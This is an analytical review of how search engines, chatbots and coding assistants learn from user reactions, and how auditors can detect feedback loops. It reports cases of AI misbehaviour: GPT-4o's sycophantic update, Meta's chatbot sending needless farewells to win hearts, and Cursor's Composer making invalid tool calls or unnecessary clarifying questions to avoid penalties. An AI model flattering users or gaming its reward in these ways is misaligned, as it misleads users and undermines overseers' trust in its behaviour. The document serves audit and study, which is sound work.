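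The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. But the study wasn't randomised, and overviews appeared more often for questions and longer queries, and those queries may lead to fewer clicks anyway. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may not have matched what people saw in March. The study is most useful as support for the experiment.

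Some searches now leave no record at Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that people made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT. People visited other websites in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and with 31.1 per cent of Google queries, although a session can contain several questions. When ChatGPT's search feature opened to people without accounts, existing users' conventional searches did not detectably change overall, but they fell in households that had previously searched less. A search engine's logs may therefore increasingly come from its heaviest users.

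With 38 per cent fewer clicks per search, a ranking system that learns from clicks needs about 1.6 times as many searches to collect the same number. The remaining clicks may come mostly from people whom the overview didn't satisfy, and whose needs may be unusual. A search without a click is also harder to interpret, because the person may have found the answer in the overview or found nothing useful on the page. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68 per cent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website.

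The overviews also invalidate old corrections for position. Agarwal and Sen found the following clicks per search on the first three results when an overview appeared at the top.

| Place among the results | With the overview | With the overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If engineers kept using viewing probabilities from before overviews existed, they would underestimate the appeal of all three results by about half. The order of results within one search might hardly change, because they lose clicks in roughly similar proportions. But if the system combined clicks from many searches to judge a whole website, sites that answer questions could seem worse than sites whose searches rarely produce an overview. To avoid this, engineers would need separate viewing probabilities for pages with and without an overview.

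The overviews could influence which sources they later use. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that they draw on supporting web pages and work alongside Google's ordinary ranking system. If an overview changes which pages people click on, and those clicks change the ranking, later overviews may draw on different pages. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

No published audit appears to have traced the whole feedback loop in a live search or advertising system, from a change on the page, through people's clicks, to the next model and its rankings. Bottou et al. and the browser experiment measured how the page affects clicks. The court record shows that Google uses clicks in ranking, but not how much they affect the rankings.

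Google could use a split-training experiment to test whether overviews change its search ranking through people's clicks. It would hide overviews from one group of users for several months and train a separate ranking model on each group's clicks. If the two models then ranked the same results differently, by more than chance would explain, the overviews would have caused the difference.

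## Audits of chatbots and coding assistants that learn from their users

Search engines learn mostly from clicks. People react to chatbots and coding assistants in more varied ways, and developers have to decide what each reaction means before they can train on it. OpenAI, Meta and the AI code editor company Cursor have each described a case in which training on these reactions went partly wrong. Outsiders can use their accounts to check which parts of a feedback loop were present and how people noticed the problem.

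### How reactions become training data

| Reaction | How developers can train on it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | As a score for the response | People may like an answer because it agrees with them |
| Heart emoji | As a label for a reward model that predicts hearts | People often send one to end a conversation warmly |
| Follow-up complaint | As instructions for writing a better answer | The complaint may reflect one person's taste |
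| Accepted code suggestion | As a reward for making the suggestion | The user may delete the code a minute later |
| Edit that stays in the code | As a reward for the edit | Faulty code can stay in a project for years |

Follow-up complaints need the most interpretation. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each complaint into rules. If a user says a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plainer language and explain the social impact. The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules and is then trained to prefer the new answer to the old one.

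*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user reply can combine a correction, a preference and a new request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort complaints from real chats. The model classified only 47.9 per cent as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a mistake in the first recipe.

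Coding assistants can learn from what users do with the code. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

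0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the user has more than a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

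As with search results that nobody sees, the log contains no reactions to suggestions that Tab no longer makes. If the model wrongly stopped making suggestions in one programming language, an auditor would find little evidence of the mistake.

A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on it could favour many short, simple suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

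Auditors should also ask which users' reactions enter the data. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, a policy that took effect on 24 April 2026 lets GitHub train on data from individual plans unless users opt out, but doesn't cover business and enterprise customers. If those customers receive models trained under this policy, the habits of programmers on individual plans will shape suggestions for companies whose reactions aren't in the data.

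### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

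That explanation is plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how a bias in people's judgements can lead a reward model to favour agreement over correctness, and how further training then amplifies that preference. But OpenAI also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and its account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. Employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) were more definite, saying that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

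#### Why the A/B test gave no warning

OpenAI's offline tests looked good before the release, and so did an A/B test with a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' reactions over the experts' impressions.

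However, the A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judges these tests by those ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Suppose flattery raises the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up from 80 to 85 per cent without making the answers better. Training on the ratings will encourage flattery, and an A/B test that uses them will show a gain of 5 percentage points. A larger test would measure that gain more precisely, but the gain would still be counted as an improvement.

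Random assignment in such a test can show that a new model causes more thumbs-ups. To find out whether the answers are better, an auditor needs a measure that training didn't reward. For example, the auditor could ask the model questions with known answers, include a wrong answer in some of the prompts, and count how often the model agrees with the wrong answer.

#### The rollback

Users began to complain publicly as soon as the update came out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Expert testers had noticed a problem before the release, but OpenAI acted only afterward. Written complaints were more useful here than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because users could explain what was wrong.

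The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. If sycophancy had been growing over several updates, comparing each version only with the one before it would have understated the total change. An auditor should therefore also compare new versions with a much older one.

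### Meta's heart reactions

Meta tested the effect of training on user feedback more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love reactions as the feedback. These are heart emojis that people can add to a response from the Meta AI chatbot, and about 0.1 per cent of responses received one.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would send a heart in response to a message. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent and treated the rest as negative, although most people who don't send a heart are probably not dissatisfied. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a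 million prompts.

| | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. This is strong evidence that the reward changed the chatbot and that the changed chatbot drew more hearts, since the versions were otherwise identical and Meta assigned users at random. The exact sizes are less certain, with Han and colleagues giving 95 per cent intervals of about 1 to 19 per cent for the smaller rise and 19 to 37 per cent for the larger. They treated every prompt as independent, but the same person can send many, so the intervals should probably be wider.

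#### Needless farewells

Users often sent hearts at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the higher weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes in several responses in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

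At the lower weight, Han and colleagues saw no repeated farewells, but "bye" had already become nearly three times as common. Counting words therefore gave an earlier warning than looking for obviously strange conversations.

The farewells can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If responses with "bye" remained twice as likely as average to receive a heart, their increase from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of responses would have raised hearts by about 2 per cent, but hearts rose by 28 per cent. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues consider the main change. It is harder to judge whether that tone improved the chatbot than whether saying goodbye at the start of a conversation did.

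The A/B test counted hearts, so it ranked the version with the needless farewells first. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. The helpfulness score also fell, although it came from another reward model.

#### What a correlation of 0.95 means

Han and colleagues also checked whether their reward model could predict the results of A/B tests. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they calculated the average predicted chance of a heart on 10,000 fixed prompts. The correlation between this average and the change in hearts when real users tried each version was 0.95.

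This correlation is good evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, but it doesn't show whether hearts are worth pursuing, because both sides of the comparison measure hearts. If people gave hearts only to flattering answers, a model that recognised flattery could achieve the same correlation. To test whether hearts are worth pursuing, an auditor would have to compare them with something else, such as accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

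Han and colleagues' main evidence for the value of hearts is that people who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. When the share of responses with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8 per cent higher. But people who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and return more often. The A/B test could have helped settle this by comparing how many users of each version came back, but the researchers report only its effect on hearts.

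The ten earlier versions had also not been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the reward model works under reward hacking. The reward model ranked the three new versions correctly by hearts, but it gave its highest score to the one with the needless farewells.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how the company trains Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, on reactions from its users:

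1. The software records reactions to the current version, such as whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
2. It turns these reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of automated tests.
4. If the tests reveal no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, which then supplies data for the next cycle.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Training appears to have rewarded these same kinds of reaction, so this test has the same weakness as the one for GPT-4o.

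#### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tool calls to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Invented numbers show why this worked. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and the model has a 20 per cent chance of success, trying the task earns an average of −0.6. A broken call is the better choice because the example is discarded and loses no points. Cursor removed the incentive by counting broken calls as failures.

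Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward didn't penalize unnecessary questions. Engineers noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward. Tab similarly got a reward of 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when it was unsure.

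An auditor can look for this kind of problem by listing every way a response can go unscored and tracking how often each happens. For a coding assistant, the list might include invalid calls, questions, refusals and tasks the user abandons.

#### Small changes add up quickly

Retraining every five hours leaves little time to notice a growing loop. A loop with a β of 0.9 completes most of its rise in 22 rounds of retraining, which would take less than five days at Cursor's fastest pace but almost two years at a company that retrains monthly.

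Testing each version against the last can also miss a slow decline. If every update made some behaviour 1 per cent less common, no single comparison would look alarming, but after 33 updates, or about a week, the behaviour would be 28 per cent less common. As with GPT-4o, a comparison with a much older version would reveal the change.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to notice. A model that cheats on a simulated task simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. As they acknowledge, this depends on the reward capturing what users want.

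It didn't in the GPT-4o case, where users in the A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic version and their reactions helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The wider public noticed the problem within days, which gives the argument some support. But by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Cursor's own examples don't support the argument strongly either. Engineers discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users. Monitoring can also catch cheating on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature but found part of the answer in a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring tools detected this without help from users.

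The argument is most convincing when users can easily see a failure. A programmer will probably complain about code that doesn't run but may miss a security flaw, and someone who receives flattering advice may never discover that it was bad. Someone also has to read the complaints. If the software only turns each one into a lower reward, the model may learn to prevent complaints without fixing their cause.

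### One biased round or a repeating loop

| Case | Evidence that users' reactions changed the model | What exposed the problem | Did the loop repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own explanation | Expert testers, then public complaints | Unknown |
| Meta AI | Three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts | Reading conversations and counting words | The study covers one round |
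| Composer | Cursor's description of its training | Monitoring the edit rate, in the case of the questions | Yes, by design |

OpenAI doesn't say whether it later trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected from the sycophantic version. If it didn't, the incident was a single round of biased training. The rollback removed that version from ChatGPT but may have left its users' ratings in the logs, so an auditor would need to check which model versions supplied the data for later training.

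Meta could test for a second round by training one heart-prediction model on reactions to the original chatbot and another on reactions to the version with more farewells. Both models would score the same set of responses. If the second model scored farewells higher than the first did, another round of training would probably make them more common. If users tired of constant goodbyes and stopped sending hearts, the second model would score farewells lower and the loop would correct itself.

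Cursor's process clearly repeats, but a growing problem doesn't prove that users' changing behaviour is driving it. Composer could ask more questions after every update because it was getting better at exploiting the same faulty reward. To tell these explanations apart, engineers could train a copy of an early version for the same number of steps, using only the reactions to that early version. If the copy's edit rate fell just as far, new reactions from users wouldn't be needed to explain the fall. The test would be imperfect, because Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data is itself more likely to push a behaviour too far.

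### When learning from users helps

Users' complaints can contain information that a model couldn't work out for itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked language models to revise flawed answers with or without a user's complaint. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, real chats | 70% | 89% |
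| Smaller model, real chats | 26% | 53% |
| Larger model, errors added by researchers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, errors added by researchers | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The results for real chats are rough, because the automated check agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Agreement was much stronger for the added errors, where a language model with information about the error wrote the complaint.

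Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a strong language model choose between the two revisions. In real chats where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. An auditor who relied on such a judge could therefore conclude that user feedback was useless when it had helped. The study tested revisions of individual answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on the complaints.

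Before training on complaints, developers have to decide which ones to trust. Wang and colleagues point out that a complaint the model didn't predict may contain new knowledge or may be wrong, and the model's predictions can't show which. In their method, the model predicts what a good answer requires and compares this with what users asked for. If the two are close, they train the model directly on the feedback. Otherwise, they train a separate critic that suggests revisions, which they found less likely to damage the model. This gives the most direct influence to feedback close to the model's own predictions, so an auditor should check whether the method filters out corrections of mistakes the model makes most confidently.

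### When repeated learning degrades a model

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small language model that retrained every night for weeks or months. In most of the experiments, the model did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and simulated users reacted to the results. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after hearing from the user, its score averaged 45 after one week, so a one-week trial would have made this system look like a success. But the average fell to 23 after two weeks, and in a separate set of runs with this judge, it was 5 after a year.

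Kongsilp also tried a separate model that judged each attempt from the user's reaction. One version of this judge wrongly counted polite thanks as approval, for instance when a user thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of the five models that learned from this version collapsed after the first night, and each of the three had trained on one to three failed attempts of this kind.

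A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained on its judgments did almost as well as those trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

Across 97 runs, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts generally ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because the models all started at about the same level. Of 20 models whose judge relied on users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never trained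 on anything.

These models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A larger model might not collapse after a few bad examples. But a second experiment, in customer service, revealed a problem that interpreting users' reactions more accurately couldn't solve. The simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it hadn't made correctly. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. After a month, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 per cent of test tasks, down from 23 per cent.

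Even training only on real successes lowered this model's overall result, to 13 per cent. About three-quarters of its successful conversations were about airline bookings, and it got better at those but worse at other tasks. This result is tentative because there were only three runs of each kind. An auditor can look for both problems by taking a random sample of the training conversations, checking whether each task really succeeded, and comparing the mix of tasks with what users ask for.

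## Audits of preference data and reward models

Companies also pay people to rate chatbots' answers. Raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train the reward model.

The answers that raters compare often come from a recent version of the same chatbot, so each version affects the data used to train the next. *Llama 2* (2023) describes this cycle at Meta. Raters compared pairs of answers in weekly batches. As the comparisons accumulated, Meta's reward models improved, and engineers used them to train progressively better versions of the chatbot.

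Engineers intend this part of the cycle. The data become harder to trust if raters' judgements also depend on chatbots, either because the raters have grown used to a chatbot's style or because they ask one which answer is better. The company would then mistake its models' influence for independent human judgement.

### Raters who use chatbots

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. According to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and check their work for AI-assisted shortcuts. The dismissals show that some raters use chatbots but not how many, because the number caught depends on how hard the agencies look.

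Futurism describes internal documents about a project in which the data company Scale AI helped train Google's models in 2023 and 2024. Contributors flooded the project with spam, including "GPT-generated thought processes", and many still got paid.

The best recent measurements of chatbot use come from surveys rather than preference ratings. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones in July and August 2025. Their software recorded typing, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected chatbot use if someone copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using a chatbot. Where they had disabled pasting, they had to judge from the answers and other records.

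| Recruitment platform | Version of the survey | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | At least 27.5% |

Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences between the Prolific groups could be due to chance, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be explained that way. An older estimate, from 2023, was that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task.

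None of these figures gives the rate of chatbot use among a chatbot company's raters, whom agencies may select and monitor more carefully. But the study does show that asking raters whether they used a chatbot and disabling pasting are both likely to fail as checks. Nobody on Prolific admitted using a chatbot, including the people whose copying and pasting suggested they had. Disabling pasting on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

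Fast work is also a doubtful sign of chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers to write text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected chatbot users typically took longer, about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

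#### Detecting a chatbot behind a choice

A watermark can reveal chatbot text in a rater's written explanation, but it can't reveal whether the rater used a chatbot to choose between answers A and B, because the choice contains no text to test. The auditor can log whether raters copy the answers out of the rating tool, although this misses anyone who takes a screenshot.

The order of the answers can provide another clue. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people talk to four chatbots side by side and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o the same conversations and a profile of each person, and asked it to rank the chatbots as that person would. The chatbots were placed in random order, so each position should have come top about 25 per cent of the time. In GPT-4o's rankings, the first position came top in 33.8 per cent of cases and the last in 15 per cent. The people's choices were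 much more even, with a slight preference for the last position.

Suppose a rater makes 200 such comparisons. A rater who ignored position would choose the first chatbot about 50 times, give or take 6. One who relied on GPT-4o would choose it about 68 times, which is enough to justify a closer look. It isn't proof, because a careless rater may also favour one position. The check may also miss a rater who relied on a chatbot with less position bias.

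An auditor who compared only average results could conclude that the ratings were sound even if many raters had handed the work to a chatbot. Taken together, GPT-4o's rankings showed almost the same popularity for the four chatbots as the human rankings did, but GPT-4o picked the individual's favourite only 40.1 per cent of the time. By comparison, people's own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time.

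Some developers openly use chatbots as raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data labelled partly by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, using much the same guidelines as the human raters. A lineage graph should include an arrow from each of these models to the reward model.

When the chatbot in training produces some of the preference labels, their share of the data limits how much feedback they can carry directly. If 10 per cent of labels come from the chatbot, and its preference for long answers rises by 10 percentage points, the preference for long answers across all labels rises by 1 point. That alone would give a feedback slope, β, of 0.1. The full slope could be larger, because training on the reward model's scores can turn a small preference in the labels into a large change in the chatbot.

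### Whether exposure changes what people prefer

Chatbots could also influence the labels of people who never consult one while rating. *PRISM-X* offers some evidence from 530 people who had described their ideal chatbot two years earlier, in 2023. Over those two years, the share using chatbots daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their old descriptions, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Only the preference for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent of participants.

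This suggests that people's stated preferences are fairly stable, but it is weak evidence about their choices. People may agree with an old statement because they want to seem consistent, and someone who still says they want honest answers may now favour more flattering ones. The study also had no comparison group of people who had avoided chatbots.

A randomised trial found that repeated exposure to a chatbot changes how people rate it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,028 UK adults were assigned to versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend, and talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth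 session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same.

A feedback loop through this effect would partly correct itself, since more exposure to friendly chatbots would reduce the reward for friendliness. But a company that collects ratings from short, separate tasks would keep measuring an effect closer to the first session's 11 points. The trial also doesn't show how experienced users would choose between two answers side by side, because each participant rated only one version. Users of the friendly versions became increasingly sad at the end of their conversations, so lower ratings didn't mean weaker attachment.

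#### A test with fixed answers

To test whether raters' tastes are changing, an auditor can keep a set of old answer pairs and have people compare them again after each release. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the more flattering answer before a release and 60 per cent do a year later, something about the raters or the task must have changed, because the answers are the same.

The auditor then has to rule out changes in the task and in the rules for excluding raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question shifted the preferences people expressed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two preference datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If a company excluded raters more strictly between two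 releases, the result could look like a change in preferences.

Rating may also change the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that people who spend long periods rating distressing material come to prefer answers that validate the user, and it outlines a plan for testing this. The paper warns that the test must separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the kinds of task raters receive, for instance if experienced raters get the hardest conversations.

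In the strongest design, auditors would randomly assign new raters to use different chatbots for several weeks, then ask all of them to compare the same pairs of responses. A difference between the groups would show that the chatbots they used had influenced which responses they preferred.

#### Training that repeats the same preference

A chatbot can also move further in one direction even when people's taste stays the same. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on ratings that participants in the original PRISM study gave in 2023. In a blind comparison two years later, returning participants preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original model.

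Fine-tuning had changed several traits, which a language model scored from 1 to 10. The table shows each change multiplied by the trait's association with people's ratings, as a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Rating points associated with each extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
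| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The fine-tuned versions scored about 4 to 6 points higher overall than the original on a 100-point scale. Much of this gain may have come from more specific answers, which are useful, but people also rewarded the added sycophancy. Training on the new ratings would probably increase sycophancy again.

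Kirk and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, but they didn't train a second time. Even if a second round had made the chatbot more flattering again, the cause could have been raters' constant liking for flattery. If raters' choices on the fixed pairs stay the same while the chatbot grows more flattering, changing taste is an unlikely cause.

Simulated users would be a poor substitute for people in such a test. In real conversations, more sycophantic messages from either the user or the chatbot tended to be followed by more sycophantic replies from the other. When GPT-4o played the user, more sycophantic user messages were followed by less sycophantic chatbot replies, so an audit that relied on these simulations would have got the direction of that relationship wrong.

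### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced a habit in its models to a reward. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but the same method could help an auditor trace a more serious one.

#### Counting the words and finding where they cluster

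After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. Staff started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. A large percentage rise in a rare word may affect few conversations, and it could have many causes, such as a popular new game, that the count alone couldn't distinguish.

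The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

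(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

A general fashion for goblins would probably have spread more evenly, but the clustering didn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy instructions alone could have encouraged goblins, and people who choose that personality may talk more about fantasy games.

#### Comparing reward scores on the same task

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

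Comparing outputs for the same task is essential. Suppose a reward model gives stories an average of 8 points and tax advice an average of 5, and mentioning goblins has no effect on the score. Since goblins appear mostly in stories, outputs that mention them would still score higher on average across all tasks. The difference would disappear within each task.

OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it examined or how large the differences in scores were. If there were 21 datasets, the reward favoured creatures in 16 of them. A reward with no preference would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an auditor who checked 100 unrelated rewards would expect about one such result by chance. Coincidence is less likely here because the clustering had already pointed to the Nerdy personality.

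The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. An auditor could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. If the score hardly fell, the reward was responding to the surrounding style. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which suggests that the reward favoured something broader than two words.

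#### Following the habit outside its segment

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 to 3 per 100 Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 1 to 3 per 10,000 other answers.

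OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. This is the most likely explanation, since both settings share the weights that training changes. But another reward that favoured creatures in both settings would produce the same pattern. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this.

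OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search needed some human judgement because most of the mentions of frogs it found were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the creature examples came from earlier models. It could determine this with exposure identifiers or some other record of each example's source.

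#### A loop that doesn't need users

OpenAI describes the following loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a particular word.
3. The model uses the word more often in later training outputs.
4. Engineers reuse some of those outputs as SFT examples.
5. The model trained on them uses the word even more.

None of these steps involves users. Users helped OpenAI notice the problem, and they could have strengthened it by giving a thumbs-up to responses that mentioned goblins or by using the word in their prompts, but OpenAI reports no evidence of either. Growth from one release to the next therefore doesn't show that a feedback loop runs through users. Holding out some users would not have stopped this loop. To check whether users are necessary to the loop, engineers can repeat the training cycle without any user data and see if the word still spreads.

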